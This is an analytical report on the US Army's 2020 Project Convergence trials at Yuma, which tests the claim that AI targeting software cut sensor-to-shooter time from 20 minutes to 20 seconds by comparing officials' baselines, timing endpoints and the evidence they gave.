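# The US Army's claim that Project Convergence cut sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds

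## How an artillery strike is timed, and why the Army wanted it faster

In September 2020, US Army officials said that artificial intelligence (AI) and networking software being tested at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona had cut the service's sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. This is the time from a sensor detecting a target to a weapon either receiving the order to fire on it or firing. Speakers differ on the endpoint, and the meaning of the claim depends on which start and end points the officials meant.

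C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020), a trade-press report from the range, gives the clearest definition of sensor-to-shooter time. It is the time from when a sensor collects its data to when a weapon gets its order, so it excludes the shell's flight. Officials said the time also varied with the quality of the network and the number of relays the data passed through.

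The trials were part of Project Convergence, which the Army calls a "campaign of learning". Army Futures Command, which is responsible for the Army's next generation of equipment, ran the project and oversaw 34 priority programmes, including long-range artillery, aircraft, armoured vehicles and the radio network. According to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, the Army had realised a year earlier that all of these would have to work together in a war, and that it should start testing them together early. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* (2020) describes the project as the Army's means of joining Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon plan to connect the sensors of every service in a single network. Experiments were to run through each year and end in an exercise. The first, in 2020, involved about 500 people and was almost entirely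 an Army exercise; the other services were to join in 2021 and allies in 2022.

### The steps of a fire mission

A fire mission covers one request for artillery fire, from the report of a target to the rounds landing. The gun crew usually cannot see the target, so someone who can see it makes the request. *FM 6-30*, an older Army field manual, divides the work among an observer, a fire direction centre and the firing unit, linked by a communications system. It also requires all of them to keep trying to shorten the time a mission takes.

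In a large formation, a target passes through several more staff cells between the observer and the gun. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) describes the process in the 4th Infantry Division at Fort Carson, Colorado. A target arrives through an intelligence database and goes to a strike cell, which vets it. A second cell manages the airspace and chooses the kind of weapon. If it chooses artillery, a third cell picks the artillery unit based on which is best placed and has the most ammunition. The target then goes to the fire direction cell that controls the howitzer. The article was published five years after Yuma, but the software that carries fire missions between these cells, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), entered service in 1995.

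The first delay is in passing on the target's location. A radar that tracks incoming shells can locate the gun that fired them almost at once, but a human observer's report can take much longer to get through. In *Reversing Negative Fire Support Trends at the National Training Center*, Buckner, Cuff and colleagues describe how this happens in a brigade on the attack. The battalions' fire support staffs move forward with their commanders, lose the digital radio link to the rear, and fall back on voice and text messages. Calls from four units then crowd one voice net, and the brigade's staff have to type each mission into AFATDS by hand. Missions that pile up this way take more than 30 minutes, and some never finish. When another brigade linked its fire support staffs by commercial satellite terminals in fiscal year 2024, operators could pass missions on with clicks instead of reading commands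 back to each other, and the queues cleared quickly. Retyping and reading back are the kind of work that software can remove most completely, but the paper gives no times for the faster missions, so the size of the gain is unknown.

Next, somebody has to decide whether the target is real, still there and worth striking. The 4th Infantry Division's strike cell did this largely by hand. *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), a post on the Lieber Institute's Articles of War blog by Captain Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer in the Texas National Guard, explains why a radar fix alone may not be enough for that decision. The fix shows where a weapon was when it fired, but not what is around that spot or whether the weapon has left. Software can combine satellite images and other reports faster than a clerk can, and can rank the results.

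A slow check is not always a careful one. Snyder, Caldwell and colleagues (2020), in *Moneyball Fire Support*, examined nearly 3,000 missions that artillery units fired during 13 exercises at the National Training Center, the Army's desert training ground in California. Three-quarters of them carried no usable description of the target, yet they had passed through battalion and brigade staffs without anyone stopping them. (The records leave out the missions that staffs did refuse, so they cannot show how often the check worked.)

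The next step is deconfliction, which means checking that a shot will not hit friendly forces or aircraft, or duplicate another unit's shot. Shells and rockets share airspace with helicopters and drones, and a fires cell, the staff who coordinate artillery and other strikes, cannot clear that airspace on its own authority. It must check the controls that other airspace users have put in place and, if it finds a conflict, change the mission or wait. Ezekannagha considers validation and deconfliction the main limits on how quickly forces can fire on enemy artillery, especially where staffs keep airspace data in separate systems or update it by hand.

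In 2020 operators had to telephone each other to avoid firing twice at one target, C4ISRNET reported. FIRESTORM, the prototype at Yuma that recommended which weapon should engage which target, automated that coordination. Airspace management changed later. Breaking Defense's *Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise* (2026) reports that the 4th Infantry Division managed its airspace manually until a new tool gave it one largely automated picture of everything in the air.

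Approval can take seconds or much longer, depending on who holds the authority. Where commanders have delegated it and the radios work, a mission can go from report to transmission within minutes. Each further level of command adds a wait. Software can put the decision and the evidence in front of the right officer sooner, but it does not shorten the time that officer needs to think. Only removing the officer would avoid that delay, and the Army has said it will not do so. At Yuma it kept a human in the loop, meaning that a person had to approve each strike. In *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders' readiness across the Pacific* (Bailey, 2026), Brigadier General Shane Taylor similarly says that current tools speed up the decision and that commanders make the final call.

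The artillery's own work comes last. *Delivery of Fires*, a chapter of another older manual, separates tactical fire direction, which settles how to attack the target, from technical fire direction, which turns the request into data for the guns. The Army automated this calculation long before Yuma. The crew must still load, aim and fire, and a towed howitzer that has just arrived must first dig its supports into the ground. Old software can cause a longer delay than any of these steps. Before the 2025 test at Fort Carson, soldiers spent over two hours working on a fault in how the older system counts days. The trial version of its replacement was ready before the crew had finished digging in the howitzer.

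### How long the guns take

Snyder and colleagues report measurements of this last stage from the months just before Project Convergence. Trainers timed only the work of the platoon's fire direction centre and its howitzers, and the average was 6 minutes 50 seconds. For an ordinary high-explosive mission, the Army's standard is 90 seconds with the M109A6 self-propelled howitzer and 105 seconds with the towed M777A2, but the units averaged over seven minutes. Even in the fastest exercise, the average for all missions was 5 minutes 27 seconds.

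Six minutes 50 seconds is about a third of 20 minutes, and it excludes the time taken by the observer, the brigade staff and the airspace check. Twenty minutes is therefore a believable baseline for a whole mission in an ordinary unit, although the study did not time whole missions. If the 20-second measurement stops when the howitzer gets its order, it leaves out the time the crew takes after that.

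Snyder and colleagues thought changes in procedure mattered more than new equipment. They wanted staffs to run a "shot clock" on each mission and to decide deliberately whether to continue with a late one. Cancelling every mission after six minutes of waiting would by itself have brought the average down to just over four minutes. They also wanted chosen observers to call the artillery battalion directly, with staffs clearing the airspace for fire in advance, though they admitted having no data to show that this is always faster. A later trial gives them some support. One of the brigades that Buckner and colleagues describe connected its radar by voice to a single artillery battery, bypassing the desks in between, and response times improved greatly even though the digital links kept failing. Removing a step may therefore give any unit some of the time saving that officials attributed to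 AI at Yuma.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Sensor-to-shooter time can be measured from when a satellite takes an image, when software or an analyst recognises a target in that image, or when an observer sends the call for fire. A measurement that starts at recognition leaves out the search, which may have taken hours. The measurement can end at the recommendation of a weapon, a person's approval, the order to the gun, the shot, the impact, or the confirmation of damage.

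Reports from September 2020 used different endpoints for the sensor-to-shooter time. C4ISRNET counted up to the order to fire. General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, spoke of the interval between a satellite or drone detecting a target and an artillery unit opening fire, which includes the gun crew's work. Lacdan (2020), in *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*, wrote for the Army's own news service that the test teams would try to get the time "to see and hit targets" under 20 seconds. Taken literally, that wording includes the shell's flight. In one of the live shots at Yuma, a cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away, and the shell would have had to average two kilometres a second to arrive within 20 seconds. No howitzer can achieve that, so the goal makes sense only if the timing ends when the gun fires or earlier.

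In Ezekannagha's account, counterfire, which means hitting enemy artillery after it has revealed its position, depends on three variables: how soon the enemy moves after detection, how long the rocket is in flight, and how long it takes to pass target data and orders to the firing unit. An army has little control over the first two, so it concentrates on the third. In her example, a rocket takes roughly one minute to reach a target 50 kilometres away. Validation, deconfliction, approval and transmission take, at best, another one to two minutes. The enemy therefore has two to three minutes to leave, and a small delay at any step can waste the shot.

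Her best case, written five and a half years after Yuma, is three to six times as long as 20 seconds. The example also shows how flight time limits the benefit of a faster order. With a 20-minute wait for the order and a one-minute flight, the rocket lands after 21 minutes. With a 20-second wait, it lands after 80 seconds. Cutting the wait sixtyfold therefore cuts the enemy's time to escape only about sixteenfold, and by less once the crew's work is included.

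How much a faster strike matters depends on how soon the enemy moves. Officers at Fort Carson concluded from the war in Ukraine that forces must move within seven or eight minutes or come under fire. If an enemy battery follows that rule, a strike after 21 minutes hits empty ground, while one after three minutes probably arrives before the battery leaves. Cutting the time from three minutes to 80 seconds helps far less, unless the battery leaves sooner than the rule requires.

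### Why tens of minutes had become too long

Murray made the Army's case on 10 September 2020, in an online talk for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He said it was "probably okay to take tens of minutes" to hit a target after identifying it when fighting an enemy like Iraq, but not when fighting Russia or China. He expected a future battle to be "hyperactive", with forces spread widely because any that stayed together and in view would not survive.

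The Army had spent two decades fighting insurgents who had few heavy guns and no air force. American aircraft controlled the sky, and the Army neglected counterfire. The 2018 National Defense Strategy shifted the Pentagon's attention to China and Russia, which have large artillery forces and might keep American aircraft away. Artillery would then have to provide more of the firepower while enemy gunners tried to find and hit it. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the Yuma trials, described the aim in Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* (2020) as getting fire onto the enemy "faster than the enemy fires on us". Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy told reporters that speed "will be the key factor in combat" (Defense Daily, 2020).

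The case for speed is strong for counterfire, where both sides are racing to shoot and move. It is weaker for a bridge or a supply depot, which will still be there in 20 minutes. It also assumes that the network keeps working. Murray himself warned that enemy jamming and hacking would leave the Army with little bandwidth for data. The Congressional Research Service asked what would happen if an enemy blocked the Army from using the radio spectrum entirely, or knocked out the satellites. It also warned that the network's links give off signals, which could reveal the units sending them to an opponent with a fast kill chain of its own (the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result).

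## What was tested at Yuma in August and September 2020

Project Convergence ran at Yuma from 11 August to 18 September 2020. The Army then staged live-fire events for its leaders and for reporters on 21 and 23 September (the September demonstrations).

Counts of the people involved differ. Roque (2020), in *Project Convergence 2020*, reports for the defence publisher Janes that Army Futures Command expected more than 500. Lacdan (2020), in *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise*, gives more than 800 soldiers and civilians, and Schauer (2020), in *The most important thing the Army is doing*, counts over 900 who came to the range at some point. The force in the mock battle was far smaller. In Army Times' *Inside Project Convergence* (2020), Murray says most of the roughly 500 people on site were data collectors and the operation was the size of a platoon, which usually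 means a few dozen soldiers.

The technical scope was narrow too. Lieutenant General James Richardson, later the acting head of Army Futures Command, recalled about 30 technologies and a single use case, sensor to shooter, at a think-tank event transcribed in CSIS's *Project Convergence*. A spokeswoman told Roque that the design called for two sensors, two shooters and two targets, and Murray said the Army hoped to link "less than a handful" of sensors and shooters. An exercise of that size can show that the links work, but it provides little evidence of how the software would cope with dozens of targets and guns, which is when a commander would most need help choosing between them.

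The scenario was a land invasion in 2035, in three phases, which Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* (2020) describes most fully. First, satellites found anti-aircraft missile launchers, and a long-range cannon fired on them, while a Gray Eagle drone flying at 300 feet destroyed the air defences' command vehicle with a missile. Next, a helicopter and the small drones it launched searched for whatever remained, and the cannon hit a rocket launcher about 56 kilometres away. In the last phase, crewed and robotic vehicles moved in and fought with mortars and direct fire. Most of the aircraft and vehicles were stand-ins for models the Army had not yet built.

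### One engagement, step by step

The visitors watched from a small warehouse. Ten operators sat at the front, below screens showing the range and the software. The first engagement of 23 September, which C4ISRNET followed from start to finish, began when satellites in low Earth orbit photographed the battlefield and sent the images to Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State. The Army had set up a surrogate there for the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN), a ground station then in development.

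There a program called Prometheus combined the sensor data and picked out targets. *AI software prototype expedites Army sensor, shooter capabilities* (Suits, 2020) describes it as machine-learning software that recognises possible threats and supplies their coordinates. In some engagements the operators sent a drone to look at what Prometheus had found before going further. According to Aviation Week, a TITAN operator at the Washington end sent the target data to Yuma.

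The target then appeared on the Tactical Assault Kit, a digital map of friendly and enemy forces on which operators can call up images and live video. FIRESTORM ran inside this map. Based on the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and the number of other threats, it recommended a weapon in a pop-up window, in this case the prototype Extended Range Cannon Artillery, a self-propelled howitzer with a very long barrel. The operators approved with a few clicks, and the cannon fired at the target, 40 kilometres away. The steps from identifying the target to sending the order took less time than the shell's flight.

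Accounts of the demonstrations disagree about which program recognised the targets. Stars and Stripes, reporting on a similar satellite-to-howitzer engagement on 21 September, said FIRESTORM identified the object as an air defence weapon, ranked it as a priority and recommended the howitzer. C4ISRNET said Prometheus recognised the targets and FIRESTORM only chose the weapon. C4ISRNET's version is more likely to be right, because the spokeswoman's outline of the first phase, written before the demonstrations, also described Prometheus passing targets to the cannon, and Suits describes target recognition as the purpose of Prometheus. Officers often called FIRESTORM the "brain" of the whole system, which may explain the confusion.

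The operators may have had to approve each strike twice. *Artificial Intelligence Helps Define Army's Future*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, says officials told reporters on 23 September that a human had to confirm the target the AI had located, and then confirm the release of the weapon the software had chosen. Coffman said the technology to do without a person already existed, so the Army kept one there by choice. But the targets were mock-ups on a closed range, so whoever approved a shot had little reason to refuse it. The demonstrations were therefore a poor test of whether a person would catch a wrong recommendation, though they could show how quickly a person can approve one.

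### What the AI did and what the data links did

In this engagement, AI found the target in the images and matched it to a weapon. Some aircraft also used AI to find targets. A Gray Eagle drone carried a payload called Dead Center, which analysed the drone's sensor data on board, so the drone did not have to send raw data to a command post and wait for someone there to identify the target. The drone also carried software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in video, and the Army compared the two systems.

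Much of the rest of the work was moving data between systems. Breaking Defense's *Kill Chain In The Sky With Data* (2020) describes how the network took in reports from the drones, merged them with other information, updated the soldiers' maps and loaded target data into fire control systems such as AFATDS. Before the exercise, the Army had expected staff to have to read some of this data off one screen and type it into another, which soldiers call "swivel chair". Murray said in C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020) that the teams had managed to automate those transfers, to their own surprise. The retyping had helped to cause the queues Buckner and colleagues described, and removing it depends more on common message formats than on AI.

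FIRESTORM's check for duplicate shots, which replaced a phone call between operators, is a similar case. The program needs data on what every gun is doing, but with that data it is simple to make sure that two guns do not fire at one target. Even its method of choosing weapons may have been fairly basic in 2020. AFCEA's *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role* (2021) reports that the version used at Yuma had only one "decision node", and that its developers were adding many more for the following year. Having ten operators sit together may also have saved time, because an Army division spreads the same work over several staff cells.

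The Army's own explanation, given by Murray and Hagner (2021) in *Project Convergence*, an article for a Pentagon journal, is that "the AI aspect of Firestorm" cut the time from minutes to seconds. Aviation Week credits satellites, an existing network and AI together. Neither source gives a time for each step or mentions a trial in which a person chose the weapon using the same data links, which would separate the effect of AI from that of the links. Coffman said the Army had come to Yuma to speed up the passing of information between the sensor and the weapon, which fits Aviation Week's broader explanation better.

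### Prototypes, nightly repairs and missed targets

Almost none of the equipment at Yuma was available to ordinary units. Most of it was not yet a programme of record, a system with an approved requirement and its own place in the budget. FIRESTORM came from a laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, and Coffman had not heard of it until July 2019. Officials said it still needed toughening for field use.

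Engineers kept the systems running by rewriting their software. Coffman called his programmers the "Pep Boys", after an American chain of car repair shops. In C4ISRNET's *US Army wants coders at the tactical edge* (2020), he describes them coding into the night to fix that day's faults, after desert temperatures had reached 120 degrees Fahrenheit (49°C). Some staff worked 20 hours a day. Programmers also sat beside the operators and changed the algorithms until they got the result they wanted. This is a sensible way to develop software, but it means the September demonstrations showed the system at its best, after six weeks of tuning to this range and this set of targets, with its developers on hand. Coffman wanted uniformed coders in every division because a unit without them could not have made such repairs.

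The network had the most problems. The Army built it for the event, largely from radios already in service, and based it on a design meant for a single brigade. Ground-to-ground and air-to-air links worked well, but linking ground to air was hard, and on many days crosswinds kept the small drones that relayed the signal from flying. Coffman concluded that the network would not be "sufficient to scale". The Army still made heavy use of its satellite links, accessing satellite data more than 350 times over the six weeks.

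Target recognition was also uneven. The Army had gathered more than 3.5 million images of friendly and enemy vehicles to train its algorithms, and an official told C4ISRNET that Prometheus's accuracy was still improving. Coffman called the software that recognised targets from vehicles and small drones "brittle" and said it needed more training, especially for use on the move over rough ground. None of the officials gave an error rate, so nobody outside the project can tell how many of the fast engagements began with a correct identification, or how often a drone had to go and check.

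Roque (2020), in *Lessons learned*, saw several shots misfire in front of the visitors on 23 September and noticed tension rising in the room as people began to ask whether the network was to blame. C4ISRNET later explained two misses. In one, a Gray Eagle drone found a target and signalled a second drone to drop a glide bomb, which the Gray Eagle was supposed to guide over the network. The connection failed and the bomb missed. In the other, the long-range cannon's shell landed right beside the target but did not explode. Brigadier General John Rafferty, who ran the Army's long-range artillery programmes, said this was the first time they had fired that type of shell, loaded with live explosive, at targets.

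The dud shell has little bearing on the sensor-to-shooter claim. The lost link matters more, because the exercise was meant to prove that machines could pass data to each other, and here the data stopped partway through an attack. Both shots could still have been timed as very fast if the clock stopped at the order to fire.

General Joseph Martin, the Army's vice chief of staff, watched the demonstrations on 21 September and compared FIRESTORM's importance for command and control to that of the wheel for transport. But he told Stars and Stripes that the prototypes were not mature enough to start building a programme around them, and the newspaper reported that units at the main training centres might not use anything like FIRESTORM for a decade.

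### What the Army says it gained

Murray and Hagner's main evidence of progress is that FIRESTORM rose from technology readiness level 3 to level 6 during the exercise. On this nine-level scale, level 3 means researchers have shown in the laboratory that the critical parts of an idea can work, and level 6 means they have demonstrated a prototype in conditions resembling real use. Moving up three levels in weeks is fast. Having scientists, programmers and soldiers in one place is a plausible reason, since Murray and Hagner say the nightly code revisions would otherwise have taken months of correspondence between laboratories. However, the rating comes from the general whose command ran the exercise. It is also compatible with Martin's caution, because it leaves FIRESTORM three levels short of a system proven in operations.

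They also point to a Marine Corps F-35B fighter that could not communicate with ground troops when it arrived. By the end of the exercise, it was sending target data to ground weapons and receiving it from ground observers. That gain came from connecting the aircraft, and their account does not tie it to AI. Richardson said that many of the technologies at Yuma could not communicate with each other because their standards and message formats did not match, so the Army set up a laboratory to fix such problems before the next exercise.

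FIRESTORM's programme manager, Ketula Patel, told AFCEA in 2021 that her team had no numbers yet for the benefit of choosing a better weapon, as opposed to choosing a weapon more quickly. She said the team planned to get them from simulations in fiscal year 2022.

### What became of the systems

Project Convergence grew quickly. The 2021 exercise included over 110 technologies and seven use cases. The series was still running in July 2026, when the U.S. Department of War's *Down to Business* (2026) showed a soldier fitting equipment to a drone at the sixth "capstone" event, at Fort Irwin in California. The three systems behind the satellite-to-cannon shot have done less well.

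FIRESTORM was a research project when it went into the 2021 exercise, where the Army planned to connect it to about 20 other systems and have soldiers use it for the first time. In January 2023, *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires* (Graham, 2023) still described it as a future system that would pair sensors and weapons for brigades and smaller units. The Army does not appear to have announced fielding it since then, at least under that name. The Army has been developing the Artillery Execution Suite, the planned replacement for AFATDS, to run fire missions. *Army’s developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end-to-end fires thread* (U.S. Army) reports that in May 2025 the new software sent a mission to a rocket launcher, whose crew carried it out as a dry run. It is unclear whether the suite includes any of FIRESTORM's code.

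Prometheus has also faded from view. In October 2020 the Army planned to build it into TITAN. *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype* (Nesaw, 2024) later announced a $178.4 million agreement with the software company Palantir for ten TITAN prototypes. The first went to Joint Base Lewis-McChord, the home of the 2020 surrogate, according to *Army's first TITAN ground station prototype delivered at JBLM* (Glidewell, 2024). The Army has therefore kept the idea of a ground station that uses AI to find targets, whether or not TITAN runs Prometheus.

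In December 2020, a prototype of the Extended Range Cannon Artillery hit a target 70 kilometres away at Yuma. The Army began building 20 prototypes, 18 for a battalion and two for destructive testing, but early tests showed that the long barrel wore out after relatively few rounds. Defense News' *US Army scraps Extended Range Cannon Artillery prototype effort* (2024) reports that the Army finished work on the prototypes in autumn 2023 and decided against production. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed four long-range weapons, including this cannon, and found that the Army had ended one because its technologies were immature. The Army still wanted the longer range and turned to howitzers that manufacturers had already developed.

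## The figures the Army gave, and what they measured

General Murray gave the 20-second figure in an online talk on 10 September 2020, 11 days before the first of the September demonstrations. CNAS's *Virtual Fireside Chat with General John M. Murray* (2020) confirms the date. According to Breaking Defense, he claimed only "some success" so far in reaching that figure. The trials at Yuma had been under way for a month, so he was presumably describing practice runs.

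In the Army's report of the same talk, published the next day, Lacdan wrote that the coming demonstration would have to take less than 20 seconds "to be successful". Both accounts can be true, since a team may reach a time on some runs and then try to repeat it in front of visitors. Roque, who watched on 23 September, also describes cutting the time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds as a goal. She thought the Army had "seemingly achieved" it, but found the events hard to follow at times because they moved fast.

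Other officials gave other figures over the following year and a half. Two weeks after the demonstrations, Army Secretary McCarthy said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the Army had cut the time for calling for fire "from minutes, down to 45 seconds or less" (Clark 2020, *Transcript*). Senior developers gave Fox News a more guarded version of the original claim, a cut from "as much as" 20 minutes to "as little as" 20 seconds. Lieutenant General Richardson used a new baseline when he presented the results of the 2021 exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

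| Date | Speaker and source | Baseline | New time | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2020 | Murray, in Breaking Defense | "Tens of minutes", to rounds on target | Under 20 seconds, with "some success" | Satellite or drone detects the target | Artillery opens fire |
| About 10 September 2020 | No named speaker, U.S. Army article | Almost 20 minutes | 32 seconds | Not stated | Data gets back to the soldier |
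| 11 September 2020 | Murray, in Lacdan | "Tens of minutes", to rounds on target | Under 20 seconds, as a goal | Seeing the target | Hitting it |
| 21 September 2020 | Coffman, in Stars and Stripes | Tens of minutes | Tens of seconds | Not stated | Not stated |
| 21 September 2020 | One engagement, described by Stars and Stripes | None | Under a minute | Satellite spots an object | Howitzer fires |
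| 23 September 2020 | Army officials, in C4ISRNET | 20 minutes | 20 seconds, depending on the network and number of hops | Sensor data collected | Weapon ordered to engage |
| About 30 September 2020 | Senior developers, in Fox News | As much as 20 minutes | As little as 20 seconds "in some cases" | Not stated | Not stated |
| 7 October 2020 | McCarthy, in Clark | "Minutes" | 45 seconds or less | Call for fire | Not stated |
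| October 2021 | Murray and Hagner | 10 to 20 minutes | Under 30 seconds | Target identified | Engagement |
| Winter 2021–22 | Richardson, at CSIS | 14 minutes on average | "Seconds" | Seeing the target | Rounds on target |

Some senior leaders gave no number. McCarthy told reporters on 23 September only that he had seen "a genuine improvement in speed" (Defense Daily). Brigadier General Walter Rugen, who ran the Army's future helicopter programmes, spoke of kill chains cut to "seconds" (Koester 2020, *Army Senior Leaders Gather at Yuma to Witness First-Year Outcomes*).

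### A best time or a typical one

Judging by the developers' wording, the figures probably differ because 20 seconds was the fastest time and McCarthy's 45 seconds was an upper limit that included slower runs. Murray's own figure rose from under 20 seconds in September 2020 to under 30 seconds in the article he wrote with Hagner a year later. If 20 seconds was the fastest time, the best-known version of the claim compares a slow case of the old procedure with a fast case of the new one.

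The 32-second figure is harder to reconcile with Murray's figure of under 20 seconds. It covers only the time until the data gets back to the soldier, who must still approve a strike and pass on the order, while Murray's shorter time includes everything up to the shot. The two times probably come from different runs or different routes through the network. A satellite image that travelled through Washington State had further to go than a report from a drone over the range, and C4ISRNET's caveat about hops allows for such differences.

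Reporters' accounts confirm that the system was fast, but not that it took 20 seconds. In the engagement Stars and Stripes described, less than a minute passed between the satellite's detection and the howitzer's shot. In the 40-kilometre shot that C4ISRNET followed, the order went out in less time than the shell took to land. That flight would have lasted more than 40 seconds, because a howitzer shell averages less than a kilometre a second over that distance. Both accounts are therefore consistent with an order sent after either 20 or 35 seconds.

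Ending the measurement before the shell lands is a reasonable way to test software, because software cannot shorten the shell's flight. An Army leader quoted in Fox News' *New Army accelerated multi-node attack enabled by AI at Project Convergence 2020* said the project's interest lay in "everything that happens before the trigger is pulled". But this becomes a problem when officials compare that time with an older one that includes the flight. Murray did this within a single talk. His "tens of minutes" ran until rounds hit the target, while his 20 seconds ended when the guns fired.

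### How large the cut is

A cut from 20 minutes to 20 seconds is 60-fold, and a cut to 32 seconds is 37.5-fold. Murray and Hagner's figures give a cut of at least 20-fold from their 10-minute baseline and at least 40-fold from their 20-minute one. The smallest cut from any pairing of official numbers is about 13-fold, from 10 minutes to 45 seconds.

These ratios make the new times look further apart than they are. Cutting 20 minutes to 20 seconds saves 19 minutes 40 seconds, and cutting it to 32 seconds saves only 12 seconds less. Once the new time is under a minute, the saving depends almost entirely on how long the old procedure took, and the officials' figures for that differ by as much as ten minutes. The baseline therefore matters more to the claim than the new time, and most of the officials said little about where their baseline came from.

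The size of the reduction depends heavily on where the timing stops. Richardson's 14 minutes is 42 times as long as 20 seconds, but it runs until the rounds land. If the shell's flight adds a minute to the 20 seconds, the comparable new time is 80 seconds, and the cut is 10.5-fold. The minute is an illustrative assumption, since flight time varies with range, and Richardson himself said "seconds" without giving a number.

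The gun crew's work can affect the total time more than the flight does. C4ISRNET's definition of the 20 seconds excludes that work, which Snyder and colleagues reported took 6 minutes 50 seconds on average. Adding that to the 80 seconds gives 8 minutes 10 seconds, a 1.7-fold cut from 14 minutes. A crew that met the Army's 90-second standard for its self-propelled howitzer would reduce the total to 2 minutes 50 seconds, nearly a fivefold cut.

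These calculations are also rough, since better software might shorten the fire direction centre's share of the time too. Even so, they suggest that an ordinary unit with the Yuma software and its old gun drill would still miss an enemy battery that moved within seven or eight minutes, the limit that officers at Fort Carson drew from the war in Ukraine. With a well-drilled crew, the unit would have several minutes to spare.

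### Comparing a field average with a demonstration

Richardson's baseline is the best described. He said that at the National Training Center, an average of about 14 minutes pass between a soldier seeing the opposing force "coming down the valley" and rounds being on the target. American soldiers play the opposing force, so the rounds must be simulated. Units there are on the move, share crowded radio nets and face an opponent who is trying to beat them. At Yuma, the targets were mock-ups, and the operators sat together in one room with the programmers beside them.

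In the engagement that Stars and Stripes described, everything from the satellite's detection to the shot, including the gun crew's work, happened within a minute. Ordinary platoons needed nearly seven minutes for their part alone. FIRESTORM does not load or aim a howitzer, so much of that difference probably came from having a crew ready and waiting.

The data path was also ready in advance. Coffman told Lacdan that passing information from space-based sensors to weapons "happened super-fast" but had taken "weeks of hard coding". The 20 seconds do not include that work, though a unit that received a new kind of sensor in wartime might have to do some of it first.

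Part of the time was saved because, Fox News reported, the target coordinates at Yuma did not have to go through higher headquarters before they reached a weapon. McCarthy said it ordinarily takes minutes to get the data to a decision maker, minutes to clear the shot, and minutes to fire it and hit the target. Software can shorten the first step the most. Clearing the shot was presumably much easier on a test range, where the Army controlled everything in the air, than it would be over a battlefield shared with other services and allies.

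Gary Lambert, who led the data analysis for the 2021 exercise, told the CSIS audience that the teams had been "optimizing on the lower end", the stretch from the satellite down to the weapon. He said they had been "kind of forgetting" how hard it is to get a satellite into the right place and keep it there, or how long they might wait for it to come round again. A time measured from when the sensor collects its data leaves out that wait, which could be far longer than 20 seconds.

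A fairer comparison would time the same crews on the same targets using the old procedure and then the new one. None of these officials described such a trial. The Army may well have had good reason to skip it in 2020, when the purpose was to get the systems working at all, but without it nobody can say how much of that time a normal unit would save.

### What jamming would do to the time

All these figures also depend on the data getting through. The Congressional Research Service asked what would happen if an enemy blocked the spectrum or knocked out the satellites, and whether later exercises would test any backup for finding and hitting distant targets.

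Clark also asked McCarthy how the Army was dealing with contested communications. McCarthy answered that the Army could disrupt an opponent's communications too, using new task forces built around cyber and electronic warfare, if it had stationed them in the right places beforehand. He did not say how long a fire mission would take under jamming.

The Army tried some of this in its next exercise, held at bases in Arizona and New Mexico in October and November 2021, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Project Convergence emphasizes importance of synced technologies*. Richardson told CSIS that the teams ran each scenario for about a week, with their communications degraded or denied on the Friday. He said that on some Mondays the teams had degraded the network themselves. He acknowledged that the Friday conditions "did have an effect" but did not quantify it.

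Colonel Toby Magsig, who directed the 2021 exercise, said the technology had adapted when his teams took away GPS, satellite communications and line-of-sight radio in turn. The equipment could switch to ground links or to satellites in other orbits. Switching lets the mission continue but can slow it down, and Magsig warned that each extra relay or translation between message formats makes it harder to keep target data good enough to fire on.

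The network could also become congested without enemy interference. On some days, Magsig said, reports of friendly positions took up 96 percent of the bandwidth because equipment was sending its location hundreds of times a second. That left little room for the pictures a commander needs before approving a strike. The problem looks fairly easy to fix by sending fewer reports and processing more data at the sensor, as Richardson proposed. But it arose with 110 technologies on the network, and a division at war would have many more devices.

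Occasional failures can greatly raise the average time. Suppose that nine missions in ten take 20 seconds and that the tenth loses its link and falls back on the old 20-minute procedure. The average is then 138 seconds, almost seven times the advertised figure but still less than an eighth of the old one. This failure rate is invented because the Army has not given one. If the Army's analysts timed only the missions that went through, the reported time might stay at 20 seconds even if heavy jamming reduced the number of shots fired.

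### The data behind the figures

None of the officials in the table gave the number of engagements behind their figure, the spread of times, the share of shots that hit, or how often the software picked the wrong target. Lambert recalled soldiers in 2021 rewriting algorithms after a "false classification of a target". Magsig said an algorithm might keep using ammunition on a destroyed target because there was no standard message to report that it had been destroyed. An order to fire on a wreck could be as quick as any other, so the times alone would not show the mistake.

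The Army probably holds much of this information. More than 300 analysts and data collectors worked on the 2021 exercise, using system logs and observers' notes, and they stored the results where analysts from all the services could consult them. Lambert declined to say how many combinations of sensor and weapon the teams had tried. Magsig said commanders had received the findings at the secret and top secret levels. That secrecy is defensible, because an enemy could use precise times to work out how long it has to move, but it also means the public cannot check the headline figure.

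Three of the four agencies that collected the data belonged to Army Futures Command, which ran the exercise. The fourth, the Army Test and Evaluation Command, is separate, but Richardson described it as working in direct support of his command, and its head sat on the exercise's board. Lambert argued that reporting straight to Richardson kept his analysts free of loyalty to any programme. That arrangement gives some protection against pressure from a project manager who wants good results, but less if the command itself wants them. None of the officials cited an outside assessment, such as one from the GAO or the Pentagon's operational test office, to support the times they gave.

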